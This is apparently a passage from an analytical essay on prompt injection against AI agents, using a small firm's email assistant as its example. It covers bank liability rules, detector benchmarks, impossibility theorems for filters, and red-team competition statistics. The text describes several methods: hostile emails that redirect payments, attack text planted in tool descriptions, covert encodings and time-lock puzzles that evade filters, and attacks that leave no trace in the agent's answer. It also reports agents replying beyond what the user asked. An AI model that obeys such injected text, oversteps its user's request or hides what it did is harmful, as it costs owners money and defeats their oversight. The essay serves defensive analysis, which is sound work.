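Several banks changed their terms in November 2026 to make customers bear losses caused by agents. In its new terms, Citi warns customers not to use outside agents. If they do, Citi treats the agent's instructions as authorised, "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave. Citi also accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had permission. Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

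A federal rule called Regulation E limits US consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. Backbase's *AI in banking* explains that the limit is $50 if the customer reports the problem within two days, and rises with delay. A bank's terms can't override these rights, because the law prevents customers from signing them away. A customer's liability for a payment made by an agent therefore depends largely on whether the payment counts as unauthorised.

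Regulation E has an exception for customers who give their card or login to another person. If that person then spends more than the customer allowed, the bank generally doesn't have to refund the money until the customer has told it to stop accepting that person's payments. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" here. The answer could decide who pays in several common cases:

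| What happened to a US consumer | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief tricks the customer into revealing a password and makes a transfer | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| The customer's agent misunderstands a request and pays too much | The customer, if the exception covers agents |
| A hostile email makes the customer's agent pay a thief | Unsettled |
| The agent leaks the password and a thief uses it | Unsettled |

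Both sides have reasonable arguments in the unsettled cases. A bank can argue that the customer chose to give the agent a login, against the bank's advice, and that the bank had no way to tell a hijacked agent from an obedient one. The customer can reply that the thief caused the transfer and never had permission to use the account, and that deceiving an agent should have the same consequences as deceiving its owner. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) reports that, under its terms, Citi may treat a thief's transfers as authorised if an agent exposed the login details. Nobody has settled whether such terms can override Regulation E.

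The small firm would have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Under the US rules for business transfers, if a bank follows a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer agreed to, and does so in good faith, it can usually hold the customer responsible for the payment. Citi's customers accept in the agreement that its login procedure meets this standard. If the assistant used the firm's genuine login to pay the wrong account, the firm would probably have to recover the money from the thief or seek compensation from the assistant's operator.

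Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, according to Albu, but officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers, as PYMNTS reported in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to court cases.

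## Why a general-purpose model's attack surface is hard to bound

Nobody can list in advance everything that will cause an agent to err, which is partly why banks and customers are arguing over who pays for an agent's mistakes. Although the small firm's owner can list everything the assistant reads and everything it can do, which gives the 20 one-step paths counted earlier, nobody can list every text that would send the assistant along one of those paths. Hardy's compiler took a file name from its customer, and a programmer could work out what any file name would do. The assistant takes ordinary language, and in practice the only way to learn what an email will make it do is to run the model on that email. Manadhata and Wing's measure can't solve this problem, because the attacker's effort depends on texts that nobody has tried yet.

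### Unlimited wording

Suppose the operator blocks any email that tells its reader to disregard earlier instructions. An attacker can make the same request in other words or in Welsh, misspell the blocked phrase, or put the request in a table. The operator can block each new version only after seeing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token emails. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more readable ones than an operator could store or test.

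The flexibility that makes the assistant useful also leaves it open to all these versions. It has to handle a German supplier's invoice and a customer's badly spelled query, so its model must understand requests in forms that its developers never saw, and some of those requests will be hostile.

A trained detector does better than a list of phrases because it learns patterns from many examples. It may still learn the wrong patterns. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on three collections of attacks. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and programming advice, AgentDojo in the results of office tools, and the third collection in a shop's product records, taken from a test called τ-bench. Liu set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts and measured the share of attacks it caught:

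| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which explains its top score there. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in the shop records, but only as short, isolated prompts. Inside the records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. It had apparently learned to recognize whole hostile documents, so training on an attack didn't help when that attack appeared in a new context. At its default setting, it also flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, including a message confirming a password change. All of these attacks came from fixed collections, so Liu treats the detection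 rates as upper limits.

### The same action can be right or wrong

Suppose the firm's accountant emails to ask for a copy of the printing company's invoice, and the assistant forwards it. The assistant had permission if the owner had told it to send the accountant whatever she needs, but not if the owner had asked only for a summary of the inbox. The email, the attachment and the tool call are identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only these can't distinguish the two.

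*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard could pick out emails that asserted authority. The test used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email asserted that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale that measures how often a detector ranks an email of the first kind above one of the second. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

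They then gave the emails to an agent running Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When the user had asked for replies, it sent them more than 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should have sent none, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The false claim made little difference because the model often overstepped the user's request without one. SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. Neither model is among the best of 2026, and the agent's standing instructions allowed some replies that the user had not requested, so these rates may not carry over to current products.

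Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that the problem can't be eliminated. An email asking for a travel refund might state that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if this is true, but an attacker can always assert whatever fact would make the action proper. An agent that believes such statements will obey some attackers, and one that disbelieves them will refuse some genuine requests.

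This argument assumes that the agent can rely only on the text. If it can look up the approval in the firm's records, it can pay the genuine refund and refuse the false one. A changed account number is also easy to check by phone. But the firm has no record to consult when an email says that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

### New abilities, tools and media

Suppose the operator tests the assistant on hundreds of hostile emails in March, and it resists them all. In April the operator switches to a model that can read images, so the assistant can process photos of receipts. Words in a photo now reach the model without passing through the text filter, and the March tests didn't cover them.

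A new ability can also make an old text dangerous. A model that can't decode a cipher can't follow instructions in an email written in it. If the operator later gives the assistant a tool for running code, the assistant may be able to decode the email and follow it, while a simple filter still can't decode it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, expected code tools to have this effect, because a program avoids the mistakes that language models make when decoding text themselves. A test archive might still list the email as harmless because it was harmless to the earlier assistant.

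### Formal limits on training and filtering

Three groups of theorists have proved limits on what better training and better filters can guarantee. Each result depends on assumptions that affect how far it applies to the small firm.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

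*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad source behaves badly whatever text comes before, and that its text can be distinguished from the good source's. β measures how distinguishable the text is, as a lower bound on the average evidence that a sentence from the bad source gives about its origin.

The proof works like a detective updating on clues. A model predicts the next words from the words so far. If a prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad source, each one multiplies the odds that the text comes from that source by about *e*^β. After enough sentences the bad source dominates, however small its weight was at the start. The length needed, in sentences, is

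(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4),

where ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to the bad source's. Take β = 5 and ε = 0.1. If α is one in a million, about 3.5 sentences are enough. If further training reduces α to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 4.9. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker less than two extra sentences, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

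Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary version, which became disagreeable too after roughly three sentences. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem does not show that a stranger's email can make the firm's assistant pay a thief. It requires unauthorised payments to form a distinct source inside the assistant's model, and nobody has established that they do. The attacker also needs sentences typical of that source, which the researchers got by training a copy of the model. Those sentences then have to outweigh the operator's instructions and everything else in the context. If the assistant has no payment tool, no change in its behaviour can move money.

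Glukhov and colleagues examined filters that judge a text by its meaning. They started from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as deleting files, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that must judge programs by their behaviour therefore can't always be right. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory.

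Filtering a model's output can fail even when texts have limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and the filter sees only the output. Any harmless sentence could then encode a forbidden one. "See you on Tuesday" could tell an accomplice that the firm has more than £50,000 in the bank, if the two had agreed on that meaning. To block every forbidden meaning, the filter would have to block every sentence. If it permits even two different outputs, an attacker who can keep asking questions can use them as yes and no to extract a secret, such as a four-digit code in 14 answers.

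This result seriously limits how well secrets can be protected, but it matters less for other harms. A hidden meaning attached to a £1,200 payment to the printing company doesn't change where the money goes, and software can check the payee without interpreting any prose. For a leak, the attacker also has to receive the assistant's output and know the code used to hide the secret. That is easy for a chatbot's user, but not for a stranger who emails an assistant that replies only to its owner. The result also doesn't cover filters that see both the input and the output.

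Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a cheap filter can protect an expensive model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a set number of computing steps, and extra computers working in parallel don't help. The sender can make the puzzle quickly. The argument runs as follows:

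1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking prompt and uses those digits to make the random choices between one word and another.
3. The filter is much faster than the model and hasn't time to open the puzzle. To the filter, the prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one.
4. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, spends the time needed to open the puzzle, and carries out the request.

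The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believed in 2025, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits. Most importantly, it shows only that *some* model defeats every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues designed that model to look for hidden puzzles. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that flaws once dismissed as contrived have later cost people money, as when a thief took more than $60 million from a cryptocurrency project in 2016.

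The theorem does not establish whether the model behind the firm's assistant would look for such a puzzle or solve it. Ball and colleagues also prove a similar limit for filters on a model's output, but only where harm is hard to judge. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. It is easy to tell whether a payee is on the firm's list, but hard to tell whether a long business plan would hurt some of the firm's customers.

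Later theorems are similarly narrow in scope. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for one class of software that rewrites a model's inputs. The result does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture or human approval, and the paper rejects the conclusion that defence is futile.

### When the attack moves to another surface

Theorems about what could happen don't establish how much testing one surface reveals about the others. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* by keeping the attack fixed and changing only where it appeared. They gave 13 models tasks from AgentDojo in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. They put the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool is for. An outsider may write that description if an operator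 installs another company's tool.

Each figure below is the share of test scenarios in which the attack reached its goal, averaged over the four kinds of task:

| Model | Text in the tool's result | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool results, but when the same text was in the tool's description, between 18% and 41% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of task. A firm that tested only tool results would have called the model safe. Sakib and colleagues also compared all 78 pairs of models, and in 35 of them (44.9%), the model that was safer on one surface was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse, so a model's rank on one surface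 was almost no guide to its rank on the other.

Testing only tool results understated the risk on the worse surface by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but two models account for most of that gap, and the median was 1.4. The study also used one main attack text, phrased as a condition for using the tool, which may sound more natural in a tool description than in a tool result. Its results don't show how the models would rank with other attack texts or on a third surface.

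A model's weaker surface was fairly consistent across tasks, however. The surface that was weaker on three kinds of task was also weaker on the fourth in 76.9% of cases. Knowing a model's developer didn't help predict its weaker surface. A firm can therefore learn something useful from a few trials of its own model on each surface, but not from trials of another model by the same developer.

In a smaller test with three models on banking tasks, one defence repeated the user's request after each tool result. The success rate of attacks through tool results fell from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Another defence, a filter that withheld tools from the model, stopped both kinds of attack, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

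*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) covered many more surfaces. Its agents worked on 40 tasks, such as repairing programs, organising files and writing documentation, by typing commands on a computer. The team hid 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, settings, program output and archives. The attacks included attempts to send out login keys or weaken a system's security settings. The team collected 41,824 runs from 19 models, and 26,220 of those runs had no added defence.

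Averaged over the models, the attack influenced the agent in 19.6% of undefended runs, according to a language-model judge. A stricter check for physical traces, such as a changed file, gave 15.4%. Rates by model ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A spending limit cut many of Sonnet's runs short, so its low rate isn't evidence of strength. The task mattered about as much as the model, with average attack success ranging from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical writing task. The rate on a task about security was among the highest, at 49.1%, so even a security topic did not reliably put the agents on guard.

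Nguyen and colleagues then took 456 attacks that had worked and replayed them on the same models in different agent software, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of them (22.4%) worked again, so a list of successful attacks on one product is a poor description of another product's weaknesses, even when both run the same model. This is an obstacle for attackers too, because most of their working attacks would need changes. The team didn't look for attacks that had failed before but would work in the other software, so that software may have weaknesses the test missed.

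### Models that recognise manipulation

The breadth that lets a general-purpose model interpret more attacks also helps it detect deception. It can interpret a hostile request in Welsh as easily as one in English, and may flag an accountant's request for a password as unusual. This gives it an advantage over a list of phrases. In the LLMail-Inject data, a language model acting as judge caught nearly all of the hostile emails, while a smaller classifier missed many.

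INFUSE offers some evidence that instructing a general model can protect an agent better than a specialised guard does. On tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded there, Nguyen and colleagues told agents running five models to follow only the user's request and to ignore instructions in files or program output. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two separate safety classifiers reduced it only to about 44%.

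But more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across 16 of the INFUSE models, the attack success rate had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but with so few models the true correlation could be zero. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of its runs and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step, carried it out, and then finished the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the owner would usually have had no failed task to investigate.

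Neither surface study included the strongest models available by late 2026, which may well do better. But even a model that understood people perfectly couldn't tell from an email alone whether the head of department had approved a refund. Spotting manipulation better can make successful attacks rarer, but the owner still won't have a list of the ones that remain.

### A finite set of actions

The owner may not need such a list. Suppose the payment tool accepts only the firm's 30 approved suppliers, at account numbers that the assistant can't change, and refuses any payment above £2,000. There are still at least 10²⁵⁰ possible emails, but any payment they cause must go to one of those 30 suppliers, whose names the owner can review in an afternoon. The attack surface remains unbounded on the input side, but the harm from any one payment is limited, even when an email is worded in a way nobody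 anticipated.

Alongside their impossibility results, Glukhov and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to limit a system to messages from a small set of approved templates so that its designers can check every template in advance. They accept that this makes the system much less useful. Formal proofs are also possible for some restricted agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked verdicts on 25 example agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted content, and only some of the designs pass. The paper also finds that a lock on the agent's tools has to take effect before the first untrusted text arrives. The method doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, such as the small firm's assistant.

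A short list of actions gives little protection if one of them is very general. The INFUSE agents had a single tool, which ran any command the model issued. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two published systems that check each command against rules drawn from the user's task, and tested both with five models. None of the ten comparisons showed a measurable drop in successful attacks, and in one, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. These results apply only to the adaptations, not to the original systems, which can restrict narrower tools. But a programming task usually requires permission to edit files and run programs, and many of the attacks needed only those permissions.

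The firm's assistant has both narrow and general tools. A payment has only three fields, and ordinary software can check each of them. An email has a body where the assistant can write anything, including a customer's address or a false promise to a supplier. The owner can limit who receives the email, but checking the body brings back the problem of judging text by its meaning.

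## How repetition and reuse favour the attacker

If the assistant ignores a hostile email, the sender can reword it and try again. A version that works may also work on other firms' assistants. Each extra email costs almost nothing, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still be worth sending.

### The defender's dilemma

Security specialists have long argued that a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success, a problem they call the defender's dilemma. O'Reilly's contents list for the programming manual *Writing Secure Code* gives as the first principle that the defender must defend all points but "the attacker can choose the weakest point".

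In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified the dilemma. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but Anderson gave the defender only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug within a year. His figures actually imply a 1% chance (10 million hours out of a billion), which strengthens his argument.

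### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose a single hostile email has a probability *p* of working, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success passes one half after 139 attempts and reaches about 99% after 1,000. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.05%, the chance after 1,000 attempts falls to about 39%, but it reaches about 99% after 10,000. The attacker therefore has to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success when the assistant is ten times harder to fool.

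The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that one email's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will succeed. Recent tests show how far these assumptions hold.

### Checking the formula against test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives attack success rates for both one attempt and several. The attacks came from a static benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people wrote against other leading models. These attacks were chosen because they worked on several of those models.

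An older result gives a check over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how that 2025 model did on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares the measured chance of at least one success with the formula's prediction:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
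| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the formula implies that an attacker almost never fails with 100 attempts, yet more than a third of them did. (The comparison between companies is rougher. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' through their public services, which may have included some.)

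Anthropic's coding tests help explain the gap. They used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Shade made 200 attempts on each scenario, 8,000 in all, and 0.56% of them succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Those successes occurred in only 13 scenarios, whereas about 27 would have broken at least once if the successes had been spread evenly and independently. With Anthropic's screening on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, in four scenarios.

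The pattern was more extreme when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, we would expect successes in about nine scenarios. The overall success rate was 0.54%, but it was 7.5% in the scenario where the attack worked and zero in the other 13.

Suppose the small firm's assistant has 40 kinds of task. In 39 of them no hostile email works, and in the last one 20% do. The average is 0.5%, the same as in the first example, but an attacker who targets one of the 39 can send 1,000 emails without success, while one who finds the weak task has a 96% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. This clustering of successes protects owners whose assistants never do the weak task, and puts the others at far greater risk than the average. For an owner, the share of scenarios in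 which at least one attack succeeded is often more informative than the share of attempts that succeeded.

Attempts can also fail together because they use the same text. If an assistant's model has learned to ignore a particular trick, sending it 1,000 times gains the attacker little. The opposite can happen when an attacker learns from each failure, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next. (The next section covers how published defences fared against such attackers.)

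These figures date from July 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection has improved further.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Gray Swan ran the contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes, and worked with government AI institutes in the UK and US and with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

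In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of untrusted content, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. One scenario closely matched the case of the small firm's missed tax deadline.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that used a screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%). More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but with only 13 models this could be chance.

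Successes clustered here too. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the final results, the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 of them, but attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro was successfully attacked in all 37.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth would have slowed if the participants had been running out of working attacks. But nobody repaired the models during the contest, so the steady growth doesn't show that attackers would keep finding new attacks after each repair. The 8,648 successes also weren't all separate discoveries. A few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, and successes against some models rose faster for a while, apparently after somebody found an approach that worked and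 reused it.

### One text, many agents

Dziemian and colleagues measured this reuse by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The sample included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. For comparison, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when rerun on the same model.

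Attacks rarely carried over in the other direction. Those that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker open model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share. An attacker may therefore do best to develop an attack against the most resistant model available and then use it on other models.

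With 44 attacks, each of those transfer rates could be off by 12 to 15 percentage points. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only a few words changed each time, and a single participant submitted every version.

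The competition changed the model and kept the rest of the agent the same. INFUSE kept the model the same and changed the agent software, and fewer than a quarter of its successful attacks still worked after the change. An attack may therefore carry over well between two firms that use the same product, but less well between two products built on the same model.

Reuse also lets an attacker make many attempts with one piece of text. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who puts hostile text on a public web page reaches every agent that reads the page, without knowing who owns them. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of following the text, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, while no single owner sees more than one attempt.

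But the 10,000 outcomes aren't independent, because the text is the same each time. If the agents also share a model and software, the text may work on none of them or on thousands. Attackers can improve their odds by testing the text in private. Anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant, send hostile emails to their own inbox, and release only a version that has worked. Researchers tested their memory attacks on OpenClaw in a similar way.

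### Why the real risk is lower than the test rates

Participants in the competition had advantages that a stranger writing to the small firm would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. They could also watch the agent's response and try again without penalty. The organisers asked providers to switch off the filters that some normally run, and most of the models had extended reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, 30% of the collected attacks succeeded against one model, Kimi K2, compared with 35% with it off.

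Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to one hostile text in one round of work. The limit doesn't cover an attacker who builds a deception over several exchanges. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, where Shade had up to 200 attempts per scenario. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice them.

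### When somebody notices the failures

The formula leaves out the consequences of failure for the attacker. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) argued that attackers face a dilemma of their own. An intruder leaves many signs, and more with each system entered, while the defender needs to detect only one of them to start a response.

A small change to the calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each email again has a 0.5% chance of working, and each failed email has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. If *d* is the chance that a failure leads to a block, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

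*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*),

which comes to about 9%, compared with 99% over 1,000 unnoticed attempts. But an attacker who can start again from ten new addresses has a 62% chance. A firm that blocks only the sender's address gains little from noticing the attack, so it also needs to recognise the method.

Bejtlich's argument applies best to long intrusions. A thief who breaks into a company's network may spend weeks moving from one computer to another, and could make a mistake on any of those days. An agent may need only one tool call to pay the wrong account, and the money can be gone before anybody reads the records. Bejtlich also accepts that detection depends on how much the defender can see, which is often outside the security team's control. In the competition, every attack that met the concealment test gave the user an innocent-looking answer, so an owner who reads only the answers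 would have missed the attack. Rehearsal weakens the argument further, because the attacker's failed attempts happen in his own account, where the defender can't see them.

### Adding layers

A defender can also make the attacker get past several safeguards in the same attempt. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, extends the repetition formula to this case. If each of *k* safeguards fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets past all of them is

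1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ.

Suppose each safeguard independently misses one attack in ten. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with two safeguards and 1% with four. Making 10,000 attempts against four safeguards raises the chance back to 63%, but adding two more safeguards lowers it to 1% again. Each added safeguard means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for about the same chance of success.

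Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a safeguard they have broken once stays broken for them. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 safeguards that each take an average of 20 attempts to break. Every attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, and the defender repairs everything after a detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is less than 5%.

However, an email assistant is unlikely to have 15 independent safeguards. Two language-model filters may misread the same email in the same way. In LLMail-Inject, about 17% of teams eventually beat four defences running together. A fixed list of approved payees is a better second layer because it doesn't interpret the email, so wording that fools the model has no effect on it.

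### One repair for everyone

A company that runs an assistant for thousands of firms can fix a weakness for all of them at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Anderson saw a similar exception to his own argument, since one compiler improvement might remove a large group of bugs. He also suggested making the security-critical part of a system small enough for its developers to find all the bugs in it.

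A new model can also act as a central repair. In Shade's coding tests with extended reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5, so an attacker would need more than twelve times as many attempts for the same number of successes. The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell less, from 23 to 13. Attacks from the public competition succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

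Developers can also search for weaknesses on a large scale before attackers find them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that the company can fix their weaknesses before wider release. Gray Swan gave each developer in the competition the attacks on that developer's models.

A central fix helps only once it is released, and Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Central fixes also don't reach a firm that runs an old open model on its own computers. Training a model to resist one attack text may not protect it against a reworded version.

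### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders can both automate their search for weaknesses, so it matters who gains when both search harder. Security writers call this the "offence-defence balance". In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn warns that the term can refer to several things, including the cost of each side's effort and the extent of the damage. He thinks asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift it towards defence either way.

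Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, a system has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to find

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal spending, the result is:

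| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

More effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After a certain point it helps the defender, who has found so many that few remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever four conditions hold:

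- An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully covered.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- One gap is enough for the attack to succeed, and without gaps it fails.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. A ship can't surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way. If both sides keep adding missiles, more and more of the attacker's get through.

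If every possible wording of a hostile email counts as a separate point of attack, prompt injection resembles missile defence. If a million wordings work and each side puts in enough effort to find 1,000, the defender will miss about 999 of the 1,000 that the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse this case. They left attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, to future work, and sending a hostile email to an agent is more like those attacks than like exploiting a software flaw.

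But there may be far fewer kinds of weakness than wordings that exploit them. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 overlapping strategies, and the template that worked in 21 scenarios suggests that many successful texts exploit the same weakness. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap favours the defender, who is more likely to have already found the weaknesses that the attacker finds. Reusing one text against many agents could therefore help defenders as well as attackers, if a model trained against some examples of a weakness learns to resist the rest. It may not, since the detector PIGuard often missed attacks it had been trained on when they appeared in a new setting.

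Defenders do better when they restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to block particular wordings, because a cleverer email doesn't add a supplier to the firm's approved list.

All of this assumes that defenders invest in security at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an attacker who makes some effort has the advantage over a company that makes none. OpenAI and Anthropic can match an attacker's 10,000 attempts with many more of their own, but the small firm can't, so it depends on its assistant's operator to switch to more resistant models when they become available.

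## Training and screening against attackers who adapt

The operator of the small firm's assistant can make hostile emails fail more often by using a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted content. It can also add screening, which means separate checks that inspect what the assistant reads or is about to do, and block what looks hostile.

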